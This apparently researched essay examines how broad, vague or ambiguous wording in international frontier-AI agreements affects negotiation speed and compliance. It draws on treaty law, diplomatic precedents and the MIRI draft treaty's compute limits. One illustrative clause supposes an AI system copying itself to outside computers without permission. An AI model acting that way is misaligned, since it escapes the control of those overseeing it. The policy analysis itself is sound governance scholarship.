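# Scope and ambiguity in international agreements on frontier AI: effects on negotiation speed and compliance

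## What scope and ambiguity mean in an agreement on frontier AI

In an international agreement on frontier AI, states agree on who may build the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time, under what checks, and what governments must tell each other about them. The drafters have to decide the agreement's scope, meaning the activities, systems, actors and places it covers. They also have to decide how precise the wording of the duties within that scope should be.

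The scope and ambiguity of an agreement affect how fast states can reach it and how well they comply afterwards. Governments that cannot agree on a limit can often agree on a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards", because it may commit each of them to less than the others hope. Whether loose wording brings an agreement sooner or only postpones the dispute depends partly on the kind of looseness the drafters choose. Everyday speech does not distinguish between several of these kinds.

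### Breadth, vagueness, ambiguity and silence

A clause is broad when it covers a lot, but a broad clause can still be precise. For example, "No party shall permit anyone on its territory to train any AI model" is very broad, yet most people could apply it without trouble.

A clause is vague when it has no sharp boundary. The term "dangerous AI" plainly covers some systems and excludes others, but honest readers will disagree about a wide range of systems in between, and a dictionary definition won't settle the question.

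Ambiguity is a separate defect, though it can also be useful. An ambiguous clause has two or more distinct readings that lead to different duties. For example, if a treaty requires "testing by independent experts", the experts might have to be independent of only the developer, or of the developer's government as well. Each reading is fairly clear on its own.

Finally, a text may omit a subject. If a treaty regulates the making of AI systems but contains nothing on their use, the parties may use them in any way that other international law allows.

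Precision is the degree to which an agreement's text settles what a party must, may and may not do. Vagueness, ambiguity and silence all reduce precision, but breadth alone does not. Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording left open on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. They often use the term for deliberate vagueness too, but vagueness and ambiguity have to be resolved differently. Parties resolve vagueness by drawing a line somewhere along a scale, where they can split the difference, whereas resolving ambiguity usually requires one side to give up its reading.

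### What a drafter needs to know about the technology

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced models at many tasks. This works well as an explanation but would be ambiguous as a treaty term, because "today" could mean the day of signature or the day someone applies the clause. If it means the day of signature, the threshold stays fixed and more models meet it as the technology spreads. If it means the day the clause is applied, the threshold rises as the field advances, and a model that the treaty covers one year may fall outside it the next.

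Developers train such a model by having computers process large amounts of data and adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. Post-training is further training after this main run that changes the model's behaviour or abilities, such as by making it better at following instructions. Deployment means putting the model to use, either by the public or only by the developer's own staff, and inference means running the finished model. Drafters have to choose among these activities because a duty attached to one may not apply to the others. For example, a ban on training a certain kind of model leaves a party that already owns one free to use it.

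A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP the developer uses in it, while a computer's speed is the number of operations it performs each second. A data centre that performs 10²⁰ operations a second takes just under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

Computation appeals to drafters because inspectors can count it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computing power, and its split between training and inference, among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. It considers current methods for examining a model's inner workings inadequate for verification. It also reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for the past decade. At that rate, it grows sixteenfold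 in two years, and a treaty negotiation can easily take that long.

### One clause in three drafts

Suppose negotiators want a clause on large training runs. They might write a safety draft:

> Each party shall take appropriate measures to ensure that large training runs are safe.

Or a consultation draft:

> No party shall allow a large training run to begin on its territory before consultation with the other parties.

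Or a numerical draft, in which the figure is only an illustration (actual proposals vary):

> No party shall allow a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP on its territory.

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its government has made it test earlier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks, and has given the other parties a week's notice of the run. May the government let the run begin?

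Under the safety draft, the government will point to the tests and call them appropriate. Another party can reply that appropriate measures would have included foreign inspectors, and neither is plainly wrong. Doing nothing is about the only clear violation. But the draft is also broad enough to cover risks that no negotiator had thought of.

Everyone agrees that this run is "large", but the consultation draft is still ambiguous because delegations understood "consultation" differently. One delegation accepted the word because it understood it as notice followed by a hearing of objections. On that reading, the government has probably done most of what it must, and it may go ahead over the others' protests once it has heard them. Another delegation accepted the word because it understood that the run would need the others' agreement, so their objections would block it. Drafters who want only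 notice can write that into the text. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme of this sort, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check the notification before granting access.

Under the numerical draft, the government must stop the run, however good the tests were. But it may allow a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP without any tests, and the draft has no rule on deployment. The word "run" is also ambiguous. Suppose the company follows the smaller run with post-training of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶. There is a breach only if the two count as one training run. A numerical limit makes only part of the clause precise, and drafters have to settle each remaining question separately.

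### From mandate to implementing decision

Loose wording can save or cost time at every stage of a treaty's life, and the effects need not point the same way.

Governments begin by giving their negotiators a mandate. A loose mandate, such as "talks on AI safety", lets the talks open before anyone has decided whether they will cover military systems, for example. But delegations may then spend their first sessions arguing about that.

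Chairs of treaty negotiations commonly put square brackets around wording that the parties have not yet agreed on. *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, by Elsig and Milewicz, recounts how the chair of the talks on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety compiled the parties' positions in this way, and how many of the bracketed passages reached the final text. Replacing disputed wording with an ambiguous word is a quick way to remove the brackets, and it should save more time where a single delegation can block adoption. Under Article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general treaty on how states make and apply treaties, adopting a text requires the consent of all the states that drew it up, although an international conference can adopt one by a two-thirds vote.

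Signature comes next. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that if a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind a state, but does authenticate the text and show that the state is willing to continue. The state must also refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is harder to apply when the treaty is vague. It is hard to name a training run that would defeat the purpose of the safety draft, but a run at ten times the numerical limit, rushed through before the treaty takes effect, could well defeat the purpose of a treaty that sets that limit.

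Ratification, the act by which a state binds itself to a treaty, usually involves people who did not negotiate it. After the attacks of September 2001, the number of signatories to the UN convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131 in three months, but ratification was slow in many of the same states. Elsig and Milewicz examined 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and found that each additional member of a state's mission to the United Nations was associated with a 0.8 to 1.9 percent higher likelihood of signing, but found no such effect on ratification. Their study concerns the size of missions and delegations, not wording, so it bears on ambiguity only indirectly, but it gives some reason to doubt that wording that satisfies diplomats will also satisfy parliaments. A minister may find an ambiguous clause easy to present at home because he can offer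 the reading his legislators prefer. But they may ask him which reading is correct, and other governments will hear his answer.

A treaty then enters into force on the terms it sets or, if it sets none, once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. Wording matters little at this point unless the drafters make entry into force depend on a vaguely defined class of states. If the treaty required ratification by "all states with frontier AI capability", for example, the parties could dispute whether it was in force.

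The implementing decisions come last, and the parties often make them at regular conferences. Disputes that the negotiators put off tend to come back at this stage. By then the parties may know more about the technology and trust each other more, but they may also have less reason to hurry.

Speed can therefore be measured in two ways. Time to signature, S, runs from the opening of negotiations to an agreed text. Time to a working rule runs from the same start until the rule is in force and its meaning is settled, so that a party can tell whether a given act is a breach. This equals S + D, where D is the further delay after the text is agreed. Negotiators use loose wording to shorten S, but it often lengthens D, so it saves time overall only when it shortens S by more than it lengthens D.

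In a hypothetical case, an exact text that takes five years to negotiate and one to ratify produces a working rule after six years. A loose text signed after two years is faster if the parties settle its meaning in less than four more years, and slower if they take longer. This comparison leaves out the possibility that states never sign the exact text, in which case a late rule from the loose text is better than none. A loose text may also do some good before its meaning is settled, if it gets officials to meet and exchange information. Signature dates are much easier to look up than the dates when meaning was settled, but they don't show when a working rule existed. Claims about speed that rest on signature alone therefore deserve some caution.

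Compliance figures need similar care. Compliance means conduct that matches what the agreement requires, whether or not the agreement changed anything. Nearly every government could claim to comply with the safety draft on the day it signed.

### How international law reads an unclear text

Careful drafting reduces doubt about a legal text's scope or meaning, but the legal commentary *Article 31* starts from the premise that no text can rule it out. Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention contain the rules for such cases. Articles 31 and 32 also apply as customary law, according to *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), a UN General Assembly resolution that sets out conclusions by the International Law Commission. These two articles therefore matter even to states that never joined the Convention.

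Article 31 requires an interpreter to read the treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any side agreements that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning prevails, which is why defining "training run" is worthwhile. The rule seems to favour the weaker duty in the consultation draft, since consulting people ordinarily means asking for their views, not their permission.

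If the meaning remains ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd result, Article 32 allows interpreters to consult the preparatory work and the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty. This helps where the negotiators shared an intention but expressed it badly. It should help much less with constructive ambiguity, because an accurate record would show that two delegations accepted the same word for opposite reasons.

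Article 33 covers treaties authenticated in more than one language. Each authentic version has equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise, and interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in each. If a difference persists, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions in view of the treaty's purpose. The article would apply, for example, if the English version used "consultation" and another version used a word closer to "agreement". None of the three articles provides for a judge, so each party applies the rules for itself unless the parties accept a court or an arbitrator.

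The parties' later conduct can also affect what an agreement means. Under the UN General Assembly's conclusions, later agreements about meaning, and later practice that establishes such agreement, are authentic means of interpretation that can narrow or widen the range of possible readings. A decision by a conference of the parties can qualify if it expresses agreement in substance, even when the parties adopt it by consensus. Repetition adds weight to a practice, and a party's silence may amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. So if a government gives notice, hears objections and lets the run begin anyway, and does this for several years without protest, the weaker reading of "consultation" gains support. This seems to give an advantage to whoever acts first and often. Companies' conduct does not itself count as practice under these rules, although it may help in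 assessing what the parties do, so for frontier AI the main consideration is what governments permit.

Such repairs have a limit. The same conclusions state that parties who develop a practice are presumed to be interpreting the treaty, not amending it, and that states have not generally recognised amendment by practice. Silence is therefore harder to fix than vagueness or ambiguity. If the treaty contains nothing on deployment, the parties will probably need to amend it, and under the default rule in Article 40, an amendment to a multilateral treaty does not bind a party that declines to join it.

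A state can also act alone, either through a reservation, which purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of a provision for that state, or through an interpretative declaration, which purports only to clarify what the provision means. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*, an unofficial copy of guidelines by the International Law Commission, classifies a statement by its intended legal effect, whatever the state calls it. A government that announces "we understand consultation as notice" is making an interpretative declaration, while one that announces "we will not consult about military training runs" is making a reservation, which the treaty may prohibit and which must in any case be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If a government makes its consent to the treaty depend on its own reading, the rules on reservations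 apply to that statement too. A United Nations document records a warning by Sir Humphrey Waldock, an expert consultant, that states usually chose declarations to avoid becoming entangled in the law on reservations.

Bilateral treaties are simpler. If one state declares its interpretation of the treaty and the other accepts it, that interpretation becomes authentic. An attempt to change the terms after signature is in effect a request to renegotiate, and the guidelines do not treat it as a reservation. In both bilateral and multilateral treaties, a declaration can expose a hidden disagreement before the treaty takes effect, so constructive ambiguity depends on all signatories showing some restraint in making declarations.

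The meaning of a clause matters most when one party accuses another of breaking it. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets the other party suspend or terminate the treaty. The conditions are stricter for multilateral treaties. A state that suspends a treaty based on a disputed reading risks being in breach itself, which may make it slow to respond.

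Governments and scholars disagree about how broad and how precise an agreement should be. Some think broad or deliberately ambiguous text is the quickest way for rivals to reach an agreement, and that they can work out its meaning once they have begun to cooperate. Others think such text postpones the dispute and weakens compliance in the meantime, so states should agree on something narrow and exact even if it takes longer. A third group wants a general treaty with detailed annexes that the parties can change without renegotiating the rest.

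## The case for broad or deliberately ambiguous text

The argument for broad or deliberately ambiguous text usually starts with a deadlock. Two rivals would both gain from most of a proposed agreement, but they disagree about one term, and each would rather walk away than accept the other's version in writing. Insisting on an exact term would prevent any agreement, whereas a word that both can accept lets them sign while each keeps its own view of what the word requires. Their officials then work together under the rest of the agreement, and what the parties do and tolerate gradually gives the disputed term a meaning. By the time somebody has to settle the remaining doubt, the parties may trust each other more, or may have found that the question hardly matters.

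Suppose each side gains G from the rest of the agreement and would lose L if the other side's reading bound it. If L is larger than G, neither will sign a text that spells out the other's reading. But a side will sign an ambiguous text if it thinks the probability that the other reading prevails, q, is low enough that qL is less than G. With G = 10, L = 15 and q = 0.5, the expected loss is 7.5, so both sides sign. They don't have to agree about q, and they are more likely to sign if each expects its own reading to prevail.

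### Open wording in the Security Council

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) examines UN Security Council Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously in November 2002 after eight weeks of negotiation. The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament duties, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". If weapons inspectors reported a further failure, the Council would meet to "consider" the situation. Britain argued that states could use force once the Council had considered the matter, because the Council had not adopted a proposal by some members to require a further decision. Opponents of the war pointed out that the Council had left out "all necessary means", its traditional phrase for authorising force.

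Byers finds both readings plausible and concludes that the members knew this when they voted. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, likewise found that the drafters had used "fixes" to secure consensus. They had deliberately left open how serious a failure had to be to count as a material breach, and who would decide.

The states that opposed a war had reasons to accept an ambiguous text. Inspections would resume, which postponed the war and might have averted it. These states also feared that the United States would otherwise justify an invasion under a broad doctrine of pre-emptive self-defence, which could have done lasting damage to the rules on the use of force. According to press reports that Byers cites, France's ambassador in Washington advised American officials not to seek a second resolution, because a failed attempt would make the war plainly illegal,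 while its legality would remain unclear if they didn't try. Byers calls intentional ambiguity a "safety valve" that gains time, and thinks the only alternative in November 2002 was no resolution.

He gives older examples. After the 1967 war in the Middle East, the Council called in English for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which arguably need not mean all of them, while the French version refers to "the occupied territories". Some delegates would accept only the English text and others only the French. The 1979 convention against hostage-taking followed an Israeli raid to free hostages at Entebbe in Uganda, and the negotiators avoided a breakdown by staying silent on such rescues, neither granting nor denying a right to mount them.

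In *Still agreeing to disagree*, Byers (2021) extended the study to resolutions on Libya and Syria, identified five forms of constructive ambiguity, and rejected the view that such ambiguity is a design weakness. His cases are good evidence that open wording can get a text adopted, but weaker evidence that practice and trust then narrow its meaning. Four months after Resolution 1441, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq based on their own reading of it, and the Council worded its next resolutions on Iraq much more tightly.

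An ambiguous clause that both sides can accept at signature can still favour one of them in later talks. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property lets members exclude plants from patents, but also requires them to protect plant varieties by patents or some other effective system. Byers thinks the contradiction was probably intentional, since the members also agreed to review the provision after four years. They would then be arguing about a treaty whose general purpose was strong intellectual property protection, which favoured the states that wanted plant patents.

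### Devices from the climate talks

In *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (2016), Susan Biniaz, a veteran American climate negotiator, catalogues the small changes of language that helped governments agree. Some avoid an issue through deliberate imprecision or postponement, so that each party keeps its position. Others compromise between positions, or make an outcome look more acceptable to a reluctant party.

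Negotiators can agree on a duty without stating the reason for it. In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed that developed countries should take the lead. But IISD's *Global Climate Change Governance*, which draws on Biniaz, notes that they disagreed about whether this was because those countries had caused more of the problem or because they were better able to deal with it. Leaving out the reason did not weaken the immediate duty, but it matters more when circumstances change. If the duty depends on ability, a country that grows rich has a stronger duty, which is not necessarily so if the duty depends on having caused the problem.

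Negotiators can postpone a decision through their choice of verb. Grist's *Phaseout or phasedown* explains that when governments agree to "consider" a proposal, they have reached no conclusion and will think about it further. Grist also lists the passive voice among Biniaz's devices. In an AI agreement, "safety tests shall be conducted before deployment" would commit the parties to testing without specifying whether the developer or its government must do it.

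Some of Biniaz's advice favours plainer text. McMahon, reporting on a talk at the University of Chicago, quotes her as saying that negotiators can sometimes agree by dropping a term and explaining what they mean. Two governments that cannot agree on what "superintelligence" is might still agree to report any AI system that copies itself to outside computers without permission. This kind of drafting avoids the disputed word while keeping the duty specific.

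Bellinger, in *Climate Change Agreements*, considers Biniaz's examples relevant to many other treaty negotiations. That seems right for reaching an agreed text. But Biniaz collected ways in which negotiators resolved their differences, so her examples can't be used to determine how often the same devices failed or how well the parties complied.

### What precision costs

There is also a case for vagueness when parties could agree on exact wording, but only with a lot of work. Scott and Triantis (2006) make this case for commercial contracts in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*. A contract for a widget weighing ten pounds is precise, while a contract for a widget of "merchantable quality" leaves a court to decide what counts as good enough. To write precise terms, the parties must foresee what might happen, work out what each should do in each case, and bargain over it. Scott and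 Triantis call these front-end costs. Vague terms save some of this effort but raise back-end costs, which are the cost of proving a case in court and the risk that the court gets it wrong.

The parties pay front-end costs for every contingency they provide for, but back-end costs only for those that occur. Even then, they may avoid most of the expense by settling. This helps explain why commercial lawyers use so many vague terms. In a database of nearly 25,000 contracts that Scott and Triantis cite, 17 percent contained a "best efforts" term and 53 percent used the word "reasonable".

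Suppose a clause on safety testing could raise twenty questions, such as whether it covers a model that only the developer's own staff use. Negotiating an answer to each question before signature takes two weeks. If the parties leave a question open and it later arises, settling it takes ten weeks. Four of the questions each have a 60 percent chance of arising, and the other sixteen each have a 5 percent chance.

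| Approach | Weeks before signature | Expected weeks afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all twenty | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Leave all twenty open | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Answer only the four likely ones | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Leaving a question open is generally better when the probability that it will arise, multiplied by the cost of settling it later, is less than the cost of settling it now. In this example, leaving every question open costs less than settling them all now, but a mixture of the two costs half as much as leaving every question open.

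Timing also affects how much the person interpreting a term knows. Eastern Air Lines agreed to buy jet fuel at a price tied to a published figure for crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation stopped that figure from tracking the market, and a court declined to choose a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have added "any other appropriate index". A compute threshold could fail in a similar way if developers learn to build equally capable systems with less computation. A looser phrase would at least leave room for a substitute.

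But a treaty on AI may have no court to choose the substitute. The Program on Negotiation's *Is the Devil in the Details?*, a summary of the model for negotiators, recommends arbitration clauses because a cheap way to resolve disputes makes vague terms safer. Without one, disputes could take far longer. If each dispute in the example above took fifty weeks, leaving everything open would take an expected 160 weeks and the mixture 48, so answering all twenty questions in advance would be fastest.

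Scott and Triantis also give a reason to trust private parties that applies less well to governments. Each lawyer in a commercial negotiation represents one party, which will itself bear the later costs. Lawmakers, they note, face problems of collective decision-making and may leave too much or too little to a future court. Treaty negotiators look more like lawmakers, since a minister can take credit for signing an agreement and leave disputes over it to a successor.

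### Confidence-building measures before limits

Agreeing on precise terms at the outset could be unusually hard for frontier AI because the technology may change before negotiators finish defining it. Political agreement is also hard to reach. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few statements on AI could be less controversial, but this one took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*.

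Some writers therefore want Washington and Beijing to begin with measures that need no agreed definition of the systems concerned. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, proposed a dialogue to build a common understanding of harms and countermeasures before anyone negotiates specific outcomes. A column in the Bengali-language newspaper Prothom Alo argues that technical exchange doesn't require deep trust or agreement about the risks, because each country has its own interest in keeping its systems under control. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) rejects a package deal and recommends that each side learn what the other fears and how it is responding. It favours narrower guardrails, however, so supporters of modest measures don't always want broad text.

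War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on security policy, carried a fuller version of the argument after the two presidents agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI, with a channel for reporting incidents. It treats these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. They do not restrain either country's AI development. It argues that arms control would be much harder because cheating is difficult to detect, states are reluctant to disclose their capabilities, and they do not know how much military advantage they would give up.

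The precedents come from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' role to crises involving information technology, including cyberattacks. The centers could take on this new subject without a settled definition of a cyber weapon. An AI channel might work the same way. If one government understands "incident" more broadly than the other, the main result is some extra messages, so L is small and the ambiguity does little damage.

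The War on the Rocks article concedes that states can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. Talks may also continue for their own sake. A channel is of little use if nobody answers. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not put him through.

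### When one side cannot live with the other's reading

Constructive ambiguity works only if each party can accept the other's reading, or at least the risk that it prevails. This condition is the best objection to using constructive ambiguity for frontier AI. If a government believes that a prohibited training run could give a rival a decisive lead, L is very large. With L = 1,000 and G still at 10, the government should sign only if it puts the chance of the rival's reading prevailing below 1 percent. Two governments might both be that confident, but at least one would be badly mistaken.

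Resolution 1441 is a weak precedent for ambiguity in frontier AI agreements. France and Russia could tolerate the American reading partly because an invasion looked likely anyway and would not be directed at them. A state that loses a race for decisive power would suffer the consequences directly, and it may not get a second chance to negotiate. *Unconstructive Ambiguity in the Durban Climate Deal of COP 17/CMP 7* makes a similar criticism of the 2011 climate talks, where postponing time-sensitive questions may have wasted a narrow window for action.

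Shared words can also conceal opposite aims. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that an agreement on terms the United States and China define differently "carries little weight". "Secure and controllable" AI could mean AI that protects its users, or AI that protects a country's own technology industry from foreign threats. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support the cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages". Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable. Byers observes that ambiguity gives power and influence more scope, so open terms may worry the weaker party most. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an opinion article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, warns that arms control language could disguise one-sided limits,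 and asks for "clearly defined, mutually applicable" arrangements even for incident reporting.

Supporters of broad or ambiguous text can reply that governments should use it first on subjects where a hostile reading would do little harm. Kimmel himself recommends low-cost information sharing on subjects where the two governments' interests generally align, such as the risk that AI helps terrorists acquire biological weapons. Supporters can also argue that a rival is free to act without any agreement, and that a government willing to cheat for a decisive lead would probably break an exact rule too.

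The last point is only partly right. Other governments could recognise a breach of an exact rule sooner, and might respond before the lead became decisive. Under an open term, they could lose that time arguing about what it means. The reply therefore seems fairly strong for incident channels and technical exchanges, but weak for limits on training or deployment. Supporters can still hope that the modest measures will prepare the way for limits, but in the Cold War it took 24 years to get from the hotline to the risk reduction centres.

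## The case for narrow and precise text

Supporters of narrow, precise text argue that ambiguity is least suited to duties such as limits on training, where a government could gain a lot by cheating in secret. Governments that suspect their rivals will cheat will accept a limit only if they can check that the rivals are keeping it, and inspectors can't check this until a breach has been defined. For example, inspectors can check a training run against a numerical limit, but not against a requirement that it be "safe".

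The same reasoning favours narrow scope, because governments that sign only what they can check will leave out the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 1963 ban on nuclear tests, which left out underground explosions because they were difficult to detect.

Suppose a government gains B from a secret breach if the other parties do nothing, and loses C if they respond. They respond only if they discover the act, which has probability p, and then recognise it as a breach, which has probability r. The government gains on average from a breach when pr is less than B/(B + C), which is 0.25 if B = 10 and C = 30. If p is 0.5, an exact rule with r = 0.9 deters the breach because pr is 0.45. A vague rule with r = 0.4 lowers pr to 0.2, which is too low to deter it.

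When the prize is very large, the parties need good inspections as well as precise text. With B = 100, pr would have to exceed about 0.77, which no wording can achieve while p stays at 0.5. An exact rule may raise p a little, since inspectors know what to look for.

### Why unclear duties lead to breaches

Precision should also help governments that intend to keep their word. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states often break treaties without having decided to cheat. They count ambiguous language among the main causes, along with a state's limited capacity to do what it promised.

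Part of their explanation is that officials usually follow an established rule because reconsidering every decision takes time and effort. This makes an outright violation much harder to argue for, so opponents of a treaty within the government tend to argue about what its words mean. Under the safety draft from the first section, a defence ministry that wants a large training run only has to argue about the word "appropriate", whereas under a numerical cap it would have to ask its own government to break the treaty.

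This mechanism is plausible, but Chayes and Chayes do not offer it as a statistical finding. They hold that nobody can measure the general level of compliance with treaties, and they treat states' tendency to comply as a working assumption. They also think a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, which depends on the interests it protects. That level might be fairly low for incident reports, but it might have to be close to perfect for a ban on training runs that could do irreversible harm, which leaves much less room for honest misunderstandings.

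### Water between Israel and Jordan

The geographer Itay Fischhendler has studied how a deliberately ambiguous agreement can go wrong, using the water annex to the 1994 *Israel-Jordan Peace Treaty* as his case. Parts of the annex are exact. In summer, for example, Israel pumps 12 million cubic metres from the Yarmouk River and Jordan gets the rest of the flow. AquaPedia's *Treaty of peace between the state of Israel and the Hashemite Kingdom* summarises a less exact provision, in which the two countries agreed to cooperate to find another 50 million cubic metres of drinkable water. The word "cooperate" left open who had to provide the water.

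Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that the negotiators had deliberately put several kinds of ambiguity into the treaty. Some let each government present the treaty differently at home, which defused domestic opposition. Others left room to adjust the allocation in a future crisis without renegotiating.

The extra water became a serious dispute within a few years. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported that a quarrel over Israel's water commitments had led to the cancellation of a ceremony to open a peace park on the border. JTA, a Jewish news agency, blamed imprecise clauses and noted that the duty to "cooperate" put much of the burden on Israel, because Jordan had few places to look for water. The United States sent an expert to help. Israel's prime minister and Jordan's king eventually settled the matter in person,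 in effect supplying the missing clause. JTA reported that Israel would help bring Jordan about 48 million cubic metres a year, half immediately and half after three years, once storage was ready.

Kalman (1999) reported in *Jordan rejects Israeli plan for less water, cites '94 peace treaty* that, during a later drought, Israel announced it would have to reduce Jordan's supply because the Yarmouk was at its lowest level since 1908. Jordan refused, citing the treaty. The treaty's precise provisions helped Jordan's case, and the dispute arose because the treaty had no clear rule for sharing a shortage.

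A second study by Fischhendler, *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008), concludes that the cost of clarifying an ambiguity rises greatly when political and water conditions are unstable, because the parties no longer see the question as only one of dividing water. The rise is also uneven, and a disagreement that passes a threshold can turn into a conflict very quickly. This is a problem for the cost argument for vagueness. The worked example in the previous section assumed, for simplicity, that every open question costs the same to settle, but if questions tend to arise when relations are already bad, the parties will have to settle them when the cost is highest.

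Still, the treaty survived. *Thirty Years of the Peace Agreement with Jordan* (2024), from the Israeli research institute INSS, calls water cooperation an exceptional success in an otherwise cold relationship. The two countries had kept and expanded the water agreements, with Israel selling Jordan another 50 million cubic metres a year from 2021. Ynetnews reports that their latest dispute concerns a separate deal for additional water, which they have not renewed since November 2025. The ambiguity caused problems for some years, but without it there might have been no water agreement at all. Similar problems may be harder to fix in an AI agreement, because a government might not find out about a rival's training run until after it had finished, whereas Jordan could tell whether the water was arriving.

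### What the MIRI draft makes exact

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which MIRI published in November 2025, is the fullest attempt to write precise text for frontier AI. MIRI is an American research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, like the MIRI draft. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), shares most of the MIRI draft's definitions.

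Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume the other is hiding AI chips. The researchers favour numerical caps partly because numbers avoid disputes over how to interpret qualitative language.

Their central prohibition is nevertheless far from exact. Parties may not develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could hardly test a system for this safely, and if they waited for proof, the ban would already have failed. Most of the practical work therefore falls to limits on computation:

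| Computation used | Main training run | Post-training run |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The draft also specifies how to count FLOP when chips work at different numerical precisions. It defines a "training run" as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. It counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, so a party can't improve an old model without limit.

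Like the numerical draft in the first section, the definitions don't specify when separate runs count as one. A developer could do twelve post-training runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP on the same model without needing approval for any of them, though together they would exceed the 10²³ cap.

The chip limits make this kind of evasion harder. Parties must declare and accept monitoring of every "covered chip cluster", which is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many. Two servers with eight H100s each are just within the limit, and adding a third in the same building exceeds it. Chips in different buildings also form a cluster if they have a fast enough connection or work together on the same task. *Article II* of the companion text counts only computing capacity,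 so it might not cover a set of slower chips with a lot of memory.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared set of this size could therefore reach the level that requires approval, but reaching the banned level would be impractical.

The draft bans superintelligence and requires parties to assume that AI development is aimed at it if that development breaks these training limits without explicit authorisation from the agreement's technical body. This presumption avoids the problem of intent that weakened the 2015 cyber agreement between the United States and China. It can also expose a party to sabotage or military force, which the draft allows as a last resort against activities "aimed at" superintelligence. A run of 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP would trigger the same presumption as one a hundred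 times larger, and the definition includes no way to rebut it. The draft requires any response to be necessary and proportionate, which offers some protection, but parties could dispute what counts as proportionate.

### What the MIRI draft leaves open

The agreement's term "dangerous AI activities" is vague, covering activities that "substantially increase the risk" of someone creating superintelligence, including early steps. Later articles make it more specific, and the parties can add detail as they apply the agreement. The term matters most for challenge inspections, which a party may request when it has credible information about such activities. Vagueness is less harmful there than in a ban, since a mistaken suspicion leads only to an inspection. But the United States and China, the first members of the governing council, must both approve each inspection, so either could refuse because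 it doesn't consider the activity dangerous.

Research is harder to define, and the two versions of the treaty define it differently. *Article VIII* of the companion text restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. It also restricts all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues narrow the restrictions to methods for training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed to reach it. They exempt research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

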